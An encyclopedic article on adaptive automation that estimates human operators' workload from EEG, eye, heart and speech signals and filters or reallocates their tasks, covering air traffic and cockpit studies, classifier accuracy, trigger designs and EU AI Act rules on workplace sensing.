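# AI systems that manage their human operators' attention and workload

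## What it means for a machine to manage its operator's attention

Some automated systems estimate how busy or alert the person working with them is, and use the estimate to change what that person sees or has to do. Researchers have proposed such systems for aircraft cockpits since the mid-1970s. Related software now sorts the scans a radiologist reads, or selects which of an AI agent's actions a person must approve. People who answer many approval requests tend to attend less to them, a decline called approval fatigue. In all these cases, the operator is the person who works with the automated system and whose job includes noticing and correcting its errors.

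One example is an air traffic display from the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile in Toulouse. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) linked it to electrodes that recorded the controller's brain activity, and twelve student controllers used it to direct simulated traffic. While the software rated a student's workload as low, the radar screen showed every aircraft. Once the rating passed a threshold, the screen showed only the aircraft inside the student's sector or on course to cross it, and hid any alarm that was not critical. It also put a blue background behind the label of the aircraft transmitting on the radio, and warned of possible collisions with a shrinking box instead of the usual blinking color.

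Most systems of this kind estimate the operator's state, apply a rule to the estimate, and then change the operator's work. They can transfer tasks between person and machine, filter the information that reaches the person, or cue the person where to look. The Toulouse display filtered and cued but did not transfer tasks. Each change alters the operator's workload and therefore the next estimate, which creates a loop. The measurement or event that sets off a change is the trigger. The filter is the part of the system that determines which items the operator sees and which it hides, delays or handles automatically. The estimate can be very crude. Some designs have no sensor, and their designers simply assume that a certain event, such as the start of a weapon delivery, means that the pilot is busy.

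Things can go wrong at any step. The sensor may register overload in a controller who is coping well, or someone may have set the threshold too low. Even if the estimate and the threshold are both fine, one of the hidden aircraft may turn toward the sector.

### Workload, awareness and the ways that monitoring fails

Mental workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to what that person can handle at the time. Ten aircraft may be a light load for a rested senior controller and a heavy one for a trainee at the end of a night shift. In overload, the demand exceeds the capacity, and the trainee starts to answer calls late or forget them. In underload, a pilot on a long cruise with the autopilot on has so little to do that attention drifts. Aricò and colleagues point out that performance declines at both extremes, which is why their display withdrew its help when workload fell.

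Vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare events over a long watch, as a security guard must when monitoring camera screens on which almost nothing moves. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. An air traffic controller has it if they see two aircraft at the same altitude, understand that their paths cross and expect trouble in four minutes. A controller who knows both altitudes but hasn't noticed the crossing paths has only the first part of situation awareness.

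Complacency, in the technical sense, means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. For example, a pharmacist is complacent if she stops counting pills after watching a dispensing robot fill bottle after bottle correctly, even though the robot gets one bottle in two thousand wrong. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. The busy operators whom designers most want to relieve are therefore also the ones prone to check the automation too little.

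Automation bias is closely related. It means following a machine's advice, or taking its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because a fire warning lights up, even though every other instrument shows a healthy engine, or a writer might leave a misspelled word in place because the spell-checker did not underline it.

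The out-of-the-loop problem is slow or poor intervention by people who have only been watching automation work. For example, a driver may react slowly when he must take the wheel after an hour of automatic steering. Early laboratory evidence for the problem was mixed. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reviewed the few existing experiments in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*. In one, by Wickens and Kessel, people who steered a tracking display by hand noticed a sudden change in its behavior faster than people who only watched the automation steer. Fuld, Liu and Wickens found the reverse in a task of assigning customers to queues, where people spotted wrong assignments better when a computer appeared to make them. But the "computer" was a replay of each person's own earlier session, so they had already seen the difficult cases. Parasuraman and colleagues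 thought the problem might occur only in continuous tracking tasks, and asked for more research.

### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

Researchers compare arrangements by counting outcomes. A hit is a machine error that the operator notices and stops, and a miss is one that gets through. A false alarm is a correct output that the operator stops by mistake. The base rate is the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong. Suppose an operator reviews 10,000 decisions and stops 80 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. The figures below are invented, and only the base rate differs between the columns.

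| | 1 decision in 100 is wrong | 1 decision in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 |
| Hits | 80 | 8 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Share of the operator's stops that were justified | 7.5% | 0.8% |

The catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the operator notices and stops, is 80 percent in both columns. But with the more reliable machine, more than 99 of every 100 interventions turn out to be unnecessary. An operator who gets that feedback for long enough has a reason to intervene less, and intervening less lowers the catch rate.

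A machine can also misjudge its operator's workload. It can miss that a controller is overloaded and give no help, or raise a false alarm and remove aircraft from the screen of a controller who was managing well. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots that they are flying too close to terrain, also produced many false alarms when airlines first installed it. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that pilots who doubt a system's reliability may not use it effectively.

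### Bainbridge's ironies and the adaptive remedy

Researchers worried about people who supervise machines long before they fitted air traffic controllers with electrode caps. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial process plants, and some from the flight deck, to argue that automating a process may increase the problems with its human operator. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and also expect the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

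Taking over requires skill, and physical skill decays without use. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas novices overshoot and make it oscillate. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only monitored a process for a long time may be a novice again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. They also need to understand what the plant is doing, which takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to rescue an automated plant doesn't have that time.

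Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments by Mackworth, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some managers made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down a number without taking it in.

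The paper makes two further points that matter for attention management. First, if a company installs a computer because it can weigh more variables than any person, and do so faster, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Second, automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Two years after the paper appeared, the autopilot of a China Airlines Boeing 747 countered the loss of power in one engine by holding a wing low, which hid the problem from the crew. When they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and went into a steep descent.

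Adaptive automation was one proposed solution. After the Second World War, designers had mostly made a fixed division of work between people and machines, guided by Paul Fitts's 1951 list of what each does better. Adaptive automation automatically changes what it does during operation to suit the operator's state or the situation. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to the computer pioneer Licklider in 1960 and credit Rouse with the first systematic treatment of it. Rouse proposed it in 1976 and a year later described a scheme for assigning tasks according to the operator's moment-to-moment workload. A 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge describes, used a simple rule of this kind. The computer took over decisions when one task was waiting and the person was steering by hand, or when three were waiting and an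 autopilot was steering. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments on the concept in 1974 and 1975 had ranged from careful warnings to ridicule, and that by 1987 they were positive but still conservative.

In their report for the US Navy, Parasuraman and colleagues presented adaptive automation as a remedy for fixed, or "static," automation. A pilot can lose awareness and skill if the machine always does the flying. With adaptive automation, the pilot flies while the workload is moderate and the machine takes over at the peaks, so the pilot stays in practice and involved but gets help when it is useful. The researchers acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated this reliably in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and they described the existing design guidelines as largely "armchair" analysis.

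A Navy research program then paid for experiments, and Morrison (1993) collected its interim findings and guidelines in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Twenty years later, Hancock and colleagues credited adaptive automation with at least partly relieving unbalanced workload, complacency and reduced situation awareness. Several of them had helped found the field, so they were not detached judges, and even they counted the best method of adaptation among the unresolved issues.

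Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are less hopeful about remedies of this type. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, they define "irony" as a solution that worsens the problem it should reduce, and they apply the term to human factors engineering itself, which relies on training, procedures, design and automation. The same criticism may apply to adaptive automation, because it addresses problems caused by automation by adding another layer of automation, and somebody has to catch that layer's errors too.

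### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Adaptive automation differs from adaptable automation, in which the operator changes the level of automation. An adaptable version of the Toulouse display would have a button the controller could press to hide distant aircraft. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) describe the tradeoff in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army. Adaptable automation lets the pilot control how much help it gives, but choosing and making the change is another task for a pilot who may already have too many, and adaptive automation removes that task.

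A controller who presses a button to hide information knows that the screen is incomplete, but may not know this if the system changes the screen unasked. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that having to request a different display would add to the load of a person under time pressure, but that no one knew how much confusion would follow from display changes outside the operator's control. Some designs fall in between. The designers of the Pilot's Associate, a program to build an intelligent aid for fighter pilots, wanted the system to act only with the pilot's consent unless delay would be disastrous. Asking for consent keeps the pilot informed, but each request takes some of the attention that the aid should save.

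### The checker and the machine that steers the checker

How quickly an operator can respond to a malfunction depends partly on where they are looking. Parasuraman and colleagues quote McDaniel's estimate that a fighter pilot who continuously watches an automated function can step in about one second after it malfunctions. A pilot busy with something else needs several seconds, and in many situations the aircraft would be lost by then. A system that manages the pilot's attention influences whether the pilot is watching when the function fails. When the operator is also responsible for catching that system's errors, the central question is how its influence on their attention changes the share of errors they catch.

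There is good reason to expect a filter to help. Attention is scarce even without one, and an operator who tries to check everything may check nothing properly. In a study by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Ephrath and Young found that manual control worked better for a single control loop but an autopilot worked better in a complex cockpit simulation, which suggested to Bainbridge that aid is most useful at high workload. If the Toulouse display removes only aircraft that cannot matter, the controller has more time for those that can, including any that the software has mishandled. In the history by Hancock and colleagues, Wickens reports finding in 2010 that more automation need not mean a worse response when it fails, and suggests that intuitive displays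 may be part of the reason.

Filtering could instead make the machine's errors harder to notice, because the filter relies on the machine's own picture of the world. Suppose that the software has the wrong flight path for an aircraft and concludes that it will stay clear of the sector. The same mistake then keeps the aircraft off the controller's screen. Extra attention to the remaining aircraft does not help, because the screen shows no sign of the missing one. Bainbridge similarly warned that an interface that is ideal for normal conditions may camouflage the development of abnormal ones. Triggering the filter by workload makes the problem worse, because it removes information when the operator has the least capacity to wonder what is missing.

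Both expectations can be true of the same system, if it makes errors on the screen easier to catch but hides others from the operator. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the machine's errors are in the hidden items, and on whether operators use the freed attention for checking or for other work. Researchers cannot determine this by measuring workload. Aricò and colleagues recorded the students' brain activity, self-rated workload and response speed, but did not measure whether a student would have noticed an aircraft that the software had wrongly removed.

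## How a system estimates workload and vigilance

No instrument measures mental workload directly, so a system has to infer it from something that tends to change with it, such as brain rhythms, pupil size, speech or declining performance. The Toulouse air traffic display is a good example to follow in full because Aricò and colleagues published every step of the calculation and then tested the finished system on people.

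### From the scalp to a workload score

The twelve students, who were about to finish three years of training, each wore nine electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the small voltages that brain activity produces at the scalp. Researchers sort the rhythms in this signal into bands by frequency. Theta waves, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, tend to strengthen over the front of the head as a task gets harder. Alpha waves, at roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, tend to weaken over the parietal area, further back. The frequency of the alpha rhythm differs from person to person, so the researchers set the bands separately for each student.

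Much of what an electrode picks up is unrelated to thinking. A blink, for example, adds to the signal in the theta band, which is supposed to indicate effort. The software used an electrode on the forehead to estimate how much each blink contributed to the other channels, and subtracted that amount. It then cut the recording into two-second slices, starting a new one every eighth of a second, and threw out any slice in which the voltage was too large or changed too abruptly to come from the brain. Such slices are common because controllers talk and move as they work. For each remaining slice, the software calculated the strength of the theta and alpha rhythms, which are the "features" it used to make the estimate.

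The system then had to learn what a heavy workload looks like in each student. Before the test, every student handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. Stepwise linear discriminant analysis searched for the features that best separated the two conditions. This statistical procedure adds features one at a time, drops those that stop helping, and gives each remaining feature a weight. The researchers added a rule that stops the search early, because a model with too many features starts to fit noise specific to those six minutes.

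During the test, the software multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the products and added a constant:

y(t) = w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + wₙfₙ(t) + b

Here f₁(t) is the strength of the first feature at time t, w₁ is its weight, and b is the constant from calibration. The score y jumps around from slice to slice, so the workload index W is its average over the last 30 seconds:

W(t) = average of y from t − 30 seconds to t

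When W(t) rose above the student's personal threshold, the software classed the workload as high and changed the display. It changed the display back when W(t) fell below the threshold.

The researchers chose a 30-second average with controllers and human factors experts. A shorter average would follow the student more closely but would make the screen switch back and forth, while a longer one would respond more slowly. If a student's score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the index takes about 14 seconds to cross a threshold of 0.48, the mean threshold in the experiment. After the score drops back to 0, the screen stays filtered for about another 16 seconds, during which an airliner at 450 knots covers two nautical miles.

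The researchers also used the calibration traffic to set the threshold. For any candidate value, they could count how many hard-traffic slices correctly scored above it and how many easy-traffic slices wrongly did. They chose the value that came closest to perfect separation, which treats a false report of overload as exactly as bad as a missed one. To check the classifier, they divided the calibration data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. On average it was right 75 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among students.

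The 75 percent accuracy is for single two-second slices. The 30-second average should be steadier, but the researchers did not report its accuracy. Neighboring slices also overlap almost completely, so if some were in the training parts and others in the test part, the test was too easy. The classifier distinguished easy traffic from hard traffic, but nobody established when, or whether, a student was overloaded.

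### What the screen changed and what improved

The designers had chosen the display's changes, including the hiding of aircraft and minor alarms, in brainstorming sessions with senior controllers and interface specialists. A blue background marked a calling aircraft until the student moved the mouse pointer over it, which gave the system some evidence that the student had found the aircraft. The system had no equivalent evidence about whether the student knew which aircraft the display had hidden.

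Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptation and one without, in random order. Traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. The adaptation switched on more often in hard traffic than in easy traffic (p = 0.04, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were really none). The workload index rose significantly from the easy to the hard period only without the adaptation (p = 0.03), and in hard traffic it was lower with the adaptation than without (p = 0.04). The students also operated the interface faster with the adaptation (p = 0.045). They rated their workload somewhat lower on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, but not significantly so (p = 0.068). Since they rated each scenario as a whole, the easy minutes may have diluted an effect that occurred only in the hard ones.

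These results are encouraging but limited. Aricò and colleagues ran seven tests on twelve people, and the four significant results have p-values between 0.03 and 0.045. The usual strict correction for seven tests requires a p-value below about 0.007, which none of them reaches. The brain evidence is also somewhat circular, because the same index triggered the display and measured whether it had helped.

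The performance score also could not show whether students missed hidden aircraft, because it averaged only seven interaction times, such as the time needed to hand an aircraft to the next sector or display its route. The score was adjusted for the number of aircraft the student handled. The most similar experiment that Aricò and colleagues cite, by Abbass and others in 2014, does not show this either. Four expert controllers worked on a simulator for 50 minutes and reported on a questionnaire that they performed better with the adaptation, but the difference was not significant.

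### The engagement index

The Toulouse system was looking for overload. NASA researchers had earlier built one around the opposite danger, a person whose attention drifts while an automatic system does the work. Their measure, the engagement index, is a ratio of three EEG bands:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

Beta waves, which the NASA software measured between 13 and 22 cycles per second, are faster than alpha and theta waves and usually accompany alertness. Alpha and theta waves grow stronger as a person relaxes or becomes drowsy, so the ratio of beta to alpha and theta should fall when attention declines.

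Researchers had no independent record of "true" engagement to check the formula against, so Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, let each candidate index control whether a task ran manually or automatically. With negative feedback, a low reading gave the person manual control and a high reading brought back the automation, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. If the index responds to what the person is doing, it should settle into short, regular swings. With positive feedback, a low reading brought in more automation, which should push the reading lower still and produce long, erratic drifts. An index that measured nothing relevant would behave much the same under both kinds of feedback. Of four candidates, beta / (alpha + theta) showed the expected contrast best. Freeman (1995) also compared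 it with two simpler ratios, beta / alpha and 1 / alpha, on a tracking task.

This procedure establishes that the index differs between steering and watching, but not whether it measures attention to the right things.

The first version of the system compared each reading with the one before, so it would take the manual task away from a person who was nearly asleep but slightly more alert than a moment earlier, even though doing the task might have woken them up. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) used a later version that compared each reading with the person's own average at rest. This version recalculated the index every two seconds over a moving 20-second window.

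Their experiment had an unusually good control. Thirty-six people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered on a cross while counting high-pitched tones. For twelve of them, their own EEG determined when the tracking task switched between manual and automatic. Another twelve each received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, so the timing did not depend on their own state. The last twelve received a similar number of switches at random. If people benefit merely from alternating between steering and watching, all three groups should do equally well.

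Average tracking error was 8.55 in the group whose own EEG controlled the switching, compared with 11.06 in the group with borrowed schedules and 10.45 in the random group. Workload ratings were about 64 in the first group and 88 in the other two. The best scores came under negative feedback, as the design predicted. These results are better evidence than the Toulouse experiment that estimating a person's state is useful, because the automation changed just as often in the comparison groups.

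The task was still simple, and nobody had to notice that the automation had failed. The system also switched about 69 times in 16 minutes under negative feedback, or once every 14 seconds. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) warns that such rapid switching makes it harder for people to keep track of whether they or the machine is in control.

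Researchers still use the index. In *Cognitive Engagement Profiling of Pilots in High-Speed, High-Threat Scenarios*, D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues (2025) recorded it from eight experienced US Army test pilots on 24 simulated helicopter flights. Individual responses varied widely, which is a problem for any design that applies one threshold to everyone.

Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) also argue, in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, that workload is easy to quantify but hard to define, and that different measures of it often disagree. They prefer to detect specific states that precede poor performance. One is perseveration, in which people persist with a plan that no longer makes sense, such as a flight crew that keeps trying to land when the weather calls for diverting. Such a crew often works harder as the plan fails, so it might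 well score well on an engagement index. Another is inattentional deafness, in which a busy person does not register an audible alarm. People with more working memory are no less prone to it, which is surprising if the cause is simply a shortage of mental capacity. A single scale from underload to overload would not distinguish these states, though each affects whether an operator catches an error.

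### Eyes, heart, voice and performance

EEG caps are cumbersome, so many designers would prefer a camera, a wristband or a microphone. *A Review of Physiological Measures for Mental Workload Assessment in Aviation* (Luzzani, Buraioli and colleagues, 2024) compares signals from such devices across 29 selected papers. The table combines its findings with those of the performance and speech research discussed below. The delays are approximate and depend on how much averaging a designer adds.

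| Signal | Usual change as load rises | Typical delay | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | More frontal theta, less alpha | 20 to 30 seconds in the systems above | Blinks, speech, movement |
| Pupil | Widens | About a second | Changes in light, poor calibration |
| Gaze and blinks | Longer fixations; blinks go either way | Seconds, up to a minute for blink rates | Glare, and how visual the task is |
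| Heart | Faster and more even beat | Seconds for rate, often minutes for variability | Physical effort |
| Skin conductance | Rises with sweating | A few seconds | Emotion, large differences between people |
| Breathing | Changes in rate and depth | Slow | Talking, exertion |
| Speech | Changes in loudness, pitch and pace | About five seconds | Background noise, silence |
| Task performance | Slower responses, more errors | Until enough errors build up | Extra effort, which hides the strain |

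Pupil size responds quickly to changes in workload. In a driving study by Gable and others, detecting these changes took fewer participants with pupil size than with heart rate. But pupils also respond to light, and cockpits get a lot of it. When US Air Force researchers tracked pilots' eyes on a C-17 refueling flight, glare, shadows and calibration problems interfered with the measurements. The researchers could still tell where the pilots were looking, which may be more useful to a system concerned with attention than an estimate of total effort.

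The meaning of a signal such as blinking depends on the task. Belkhiria and Peysakhovich found that people blinked more as load increased in laboratory tasks, whereas Wilson found that ten pilots in real flights blinked less during the most visually demanding stretches. A system trained in one of these settings would misjudge workload in the other.

Findings on heart measures also conflict. In a flight simulator study by Wei and others, heart rate variability changed with workload but heart rate did not, probably because it mainly reflected physical effort. In real flight, Wilson found that heart rate was more sensitive to workload than its variability. Luzzani and colleagues concluded that no existing method is reliable enough for real-time monitoring in the next generation of aircraft, and they recommend combining several signals with a record of what the pilot is doing.

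A microphone is less intrusive than an electrode and can be used to estimate the effort of speaking, which is only one component of workload. In *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025) calculate loudness, pitch, speaking rate and the proportion of time with a voice present over a five-second window that advances one second at a time. A neural network turns these measurements into a score, which is zero when nobody speaks. A controller who has gone quiet because of overload would therefore score the same as one with nothing to do, and another sensor would be needed to tell them apart.

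Measuring task performance requires no sensor on the body. However, Montgomery explains that people work harder to protect their main task, so their performance on it may hold up until shortly before it collapses. Researchers therefore also measure performance on a secondary task, such as resetting gauges, which tends to suffer first because it gets only leftover capacity. Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich uses a related method for military helicopters. Its software compares the crew's actions with the mission plan and infers trouble when expected actions don't happen.

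Performance measures are especially weak for highly automated work because, as Prinzel and colleagues point out, people who supervise automation do very little that can be scored. An operator who presses a button twice an hour gives almost no evidence of whether they are alert. This is the main reason to use physiological measures. Some designers instead estimate workload from the traffic or the phase of flight, without measuring the operator.

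### How often an overload call is wrong

The usefulness of a classifier that is right 75 percent of the time depends on how often the operator is overloaded. If overload is rare, most of the classifier's overload detections will be false, just as most interventions are unnecessary when a machine rarely errs.

Suppose a controller is overloaded in 20 of 100 moments in a shift, and a detector is right 75 percent of the time whether or not the controller is overloaded. The detector correctly reports overload in 15 of the 20 overloaded moments and misses 5. It also wrongly reports overload in 20 of the other 80 moments, so 20 of its 35 overload reports, or 57 percent, are wrong.

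In symbols, if a is the detector's accuracy in both states and p is the share of time in overload, the share of overload calls that are wrong is

(1 − a)(1 − p) / [(1 − a)(1 − p) + a·p]

The Toulouse calibration used equal amounts of easy and hard traffic. At that ratio, a detector like this one would be wrong in only 25 percent of its overload calls. If overload takes up 5 percent of a real shift, it would be wrong in 86 percent of them. Better sensing helps, but even with 90 percent accuracy and overload 20 percent of the time, 31 percent of the overload calls would be wrong.

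The harm from wrongly detecting overload depends on how the system responds. An unnecessary blue highlight does little harm, but hiding aircraft from a controller who could have watched them all removes a chance to catch an error, without any benefit. A designer could raise the threshold so that the filter acts only on strong evidence, and accept that it will miss more cases of overload. Choosing the threshold that best separates two calibration sessions doesn't take this trade-off into account.

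### What counts as the true workload

Every accuracy figure is based on comparing the software's estimate with a record of the correct answer, known as a label. *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined where the labels came from in 75 studies published between 2015 and 2025. In 41 studies, or 55 percent, the label came from task difficulty or performance. In 21, or 28 percent, it came from people's own ratings, usually given after they had finished. The rest used fixed rules or a mix of methods. The reviewers found no agreed standard.

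A difficulty label assigns the same workload to everyone who handles the same traffic, regardless of ability. To address this, McKendrick and others used a statistical model from educational testing that accounts for both the difficulty of the task and the ability of the person, and classifiers trained on its labels did better. Ratings have a different problem. A rating given after 15 minutes doesn't show which of those minutes were hard, so a model trained on it can at best learn to distinguish hard sessions from easy ones.

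*Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), a study from the University of Colorado Boulder, raises a stronger objection. If the label is just the difficulty of the task, a system can usually observe that without measuring the operator's body. In air traffic control, it could count the aircraft. A sensor is useful only if it adds information about the person that the aircraft count leaves out, and a study that uses the amount of traffic as its label cannot show that it does.

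### New people, new tasks and working systems

The Toulouse students each needed their own calibration session, but companies would prefer a sensor that works on anyone without one. Das and colleagues found an average accuracy of 85.6 percent in 44 studies that tested models on the same people they were trained on, and 80.3 percent in 13 studies that tested them on new people. The two averages come from different studies with different tasks, so the small gap between them may not show how much accuracy drops on new people. Some of the best results also come from easy conditions. One study reported nearly 99 percent accuracy on new people, but it tested ten male volunteers on a simple memory task.

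Changing the task can reduce a workload classifier's accuracy more than changing the person. A classifier by Zhao and others reached 95 percent accuracy within one difficulty level, 72 percent across levels and 54 percent across tasks. An air traffic center that installs new software or gives its controllers a new procedure could unknowingly reduce the accuracy of its workload monitor.

In the Colorado habitat study, researchers tried to estimate operators' states without background information about them. Ten people supervised a simulated system that kept the air in a spacecraft breathable, while the researchers recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements. After each trial, the participants rated their workload, trust in the automation and situation awareness. The researchers built a model from nine people's data and tested it on the tenth, repeating this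 until each person had been the test case. They scored the predictions with Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than guessing the average. Predictions scored 0.46 for workload and 0.74 for situation awareness.

That is a success for a model that was not trained on the person's data, but the sample was very small. The automation gave wrong advice in four of each participant's 15 trials. Three times, a participant gave the maximum workload rating after a trial with unreliable automation. The researchers dropped those three trials from the workload model, reasoning that the ratings were that high because the automation had made the task impossible. They may be right, but a system meant to support people who catch machine errors has to work when the automation is unreliable and workload is high.

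Situation awareness is arguably the better thing to sense, since it is closer to what an operator needs to notice an error. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tested this more strictly. They paused a flight task twelve times, blanked the screen and asked 31 participants factual questions about what had been on it, what it meant and what would happen next. Predictions from six kinds of sensor had a Q² of 0.36 for the total score, 0.14 for perceiving the current state, 0.00 for understanding what the information meant and 0.26 for predicting what came next.

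This result differs sharply from the 0.74 in the habitat study. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so the gap can't be attributed to a single cause, but one of them predicted people's own sense of their awareness, while the other predicted their actual awareness. Operators who are confidently wrong about the state of an automated system most need help, and a model trained on their own ratings would learn not to give it to them.

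In the review by Das and colleagues, 64 of the 75 studies analyzed recordings after the event, so the average accuracy of 80 or 85 percent mostly describes models that have not been used to adjust an operator's work. Only seven studies, including the Toulouse experiment, tested a system that changed a person's work in response to a live estimate. Another of the seven measured blood oxygen in the brains of eight licensed pilots and used a language model to choose cues for them in a virtual cockpit, which kept them at the intended workload for longer. A third adjusted the steering assistance of 24 people in a driving simulator and improved their lane-keeping. Several of the seven reported lower workload and better performance.

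### Sensors on workers and the law

A sensor that can detect when a controller is tired or struggling also produces data that an employer might want. The habitat researchers cite a survey in which construction workers were reluctant to wear such devices, partly because they worried about managers seeing their data. The researchers suggest that models that need no personal background information would reduce the privacy risk. However, a heartbeat recorded at a known desk on a known shift is still easy to trace to the person.

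The European Union's AI Act restricts some of this sensing. It bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 44* page attributes the ban to the intrusiveness of such systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. The ban applies only when all its conditions are met, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, so it would not cover software that infers emotion only from written text, for instance. But biometric data includes typing patterns and posture as well as faces, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the ban also covers inferring people's intentions.

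Fatigue falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. The definition, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* page, lists states such as anger, excitement and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and gives the example of systems that detect tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) take the same position. The law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* contrasts the pilot example with one that does count as emotion recognition, a call center that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger.

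The Commission narrowly interprets the safety exception for systems that infer emotion. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) notes that the exception does not cover general wellbeing, so an employer may not use such a system to detect burnout or depression at work.

Mental workload is harder to classify because the definition lists it as neither an emotion nor a physical state. An index of theta and alpha waves that only triggers a display change looks much closer to fatigue detection than to the call center. But researchers often train workload models on the NASA Task Load Index, which includes frustration as one of its six scales. Skin conductance also reflects emotion as much as effort. A company that used the same sensors to report which controllers were frustrated or anxious would be inferring emotions at work, and would need to show that it did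 so strictly for medical or safety reasons.

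## The rules that decide when the system steps in

A system needs a rule to turn an estimate of workload into an action. The Toulouse display used about the simplest rule possible, a single threshold for each student. Other designs respond to events outside the operator, combine several measurements, or take into account how disruptive an interruption would be. Designers also have to decide whether the system can make a change alone or needs the operator's agreement.

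### Five kinds of trigger

Researchers usually distinguish five families of trigger: critical events, the operator's performance, physiology, a model of the operator, and hybrids of these.

A critical event is an event in the outside world that designers have chosen in advance to trigger a change in what the system does. Parasuraman and colleagues give the example of Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships. When an enemy aircraft comes within a set range, Aegis can prepare a missile and leave the operator to press the fire button. In its fully automatic mode, it starts the ship's defenses without waiting for anyone. Rules like this need no sensor on the operator's body, and people can read them before the mission. But under these rules, a crew gets the same help whether or not it is overloaded. The rules also cover only the events somebody thought of, and Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995),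 in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, argue that designers cannot foresee every condition that affects an operator's performance.

A performance trigger reacts when the operator's work gets worse. In an air traffic experiment that Clamann (2003) describes in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, people directed traffic while watching a set of gauges, and the computer changed the automation of the traffic task according to how well they watched the gauges. Real controllers don't have this second task, and giving them an artificial one is undesirable. De Greef and Arciszewski (2009), in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, instead measured performance on the main task at a naval workstation, but found that significant events were rare and that reaction times to them varied widely.

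Physiological triggers, such as the Toulouse index, work even when the operator does nothing visible. They typically fail because the signals are ambiguous, since an operator with a racing heart may be working hard and doing well. The result also depends on what the system does when triggered. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared heart-rate and performance triggers, each with a complete or a partial handover of the task. Adaptive allocation reduced errors overall, but the heart-rate trigger with a partial handover led to about 114 percent more errors than the other combinations, which did not differ significantly from one another.

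A model-based trigger predicts the operator's load or intentions. For example, software by Geddes compared a pilot's actions with scripts of typical plans to infer the pilot's intentions. Such a model is only as good as the theory behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that in combat an adversary will do everything possible to make the situation unpredictable. The software may misclassify a pilot who improvises a good response as one who has lost track of the situation.

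Hybrids combine triggers so that one can compensate for another's weakness. De Greef and Arciszewski designed one for naval command centers, where operators identify contacts, the aircraft and ships around their own vessel. The software and the operator each keep a record of what every contact is. The trigger uses the number of disagreements between the two records, how long the operator takes to react to them, the total number of contacts, and the number that are hard to judge. A separate critical-event rule serves as a backup, for instance when a contact is still unidentified at a critical distance.

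Data from eight members of the Dutch navy suggest why one measurement is not enough. In scenarios with more ambiguous contacts, they responded more slowly and left more contacts waiting for identification, yet they did not rate their workload as higher. A trigger that relied on those ratings would have missed the problem. De Greef and Arciszewski think the participants kept their effort at a comfortable level by attending to a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk. One participant admitted that he should have given the maximum rating for much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

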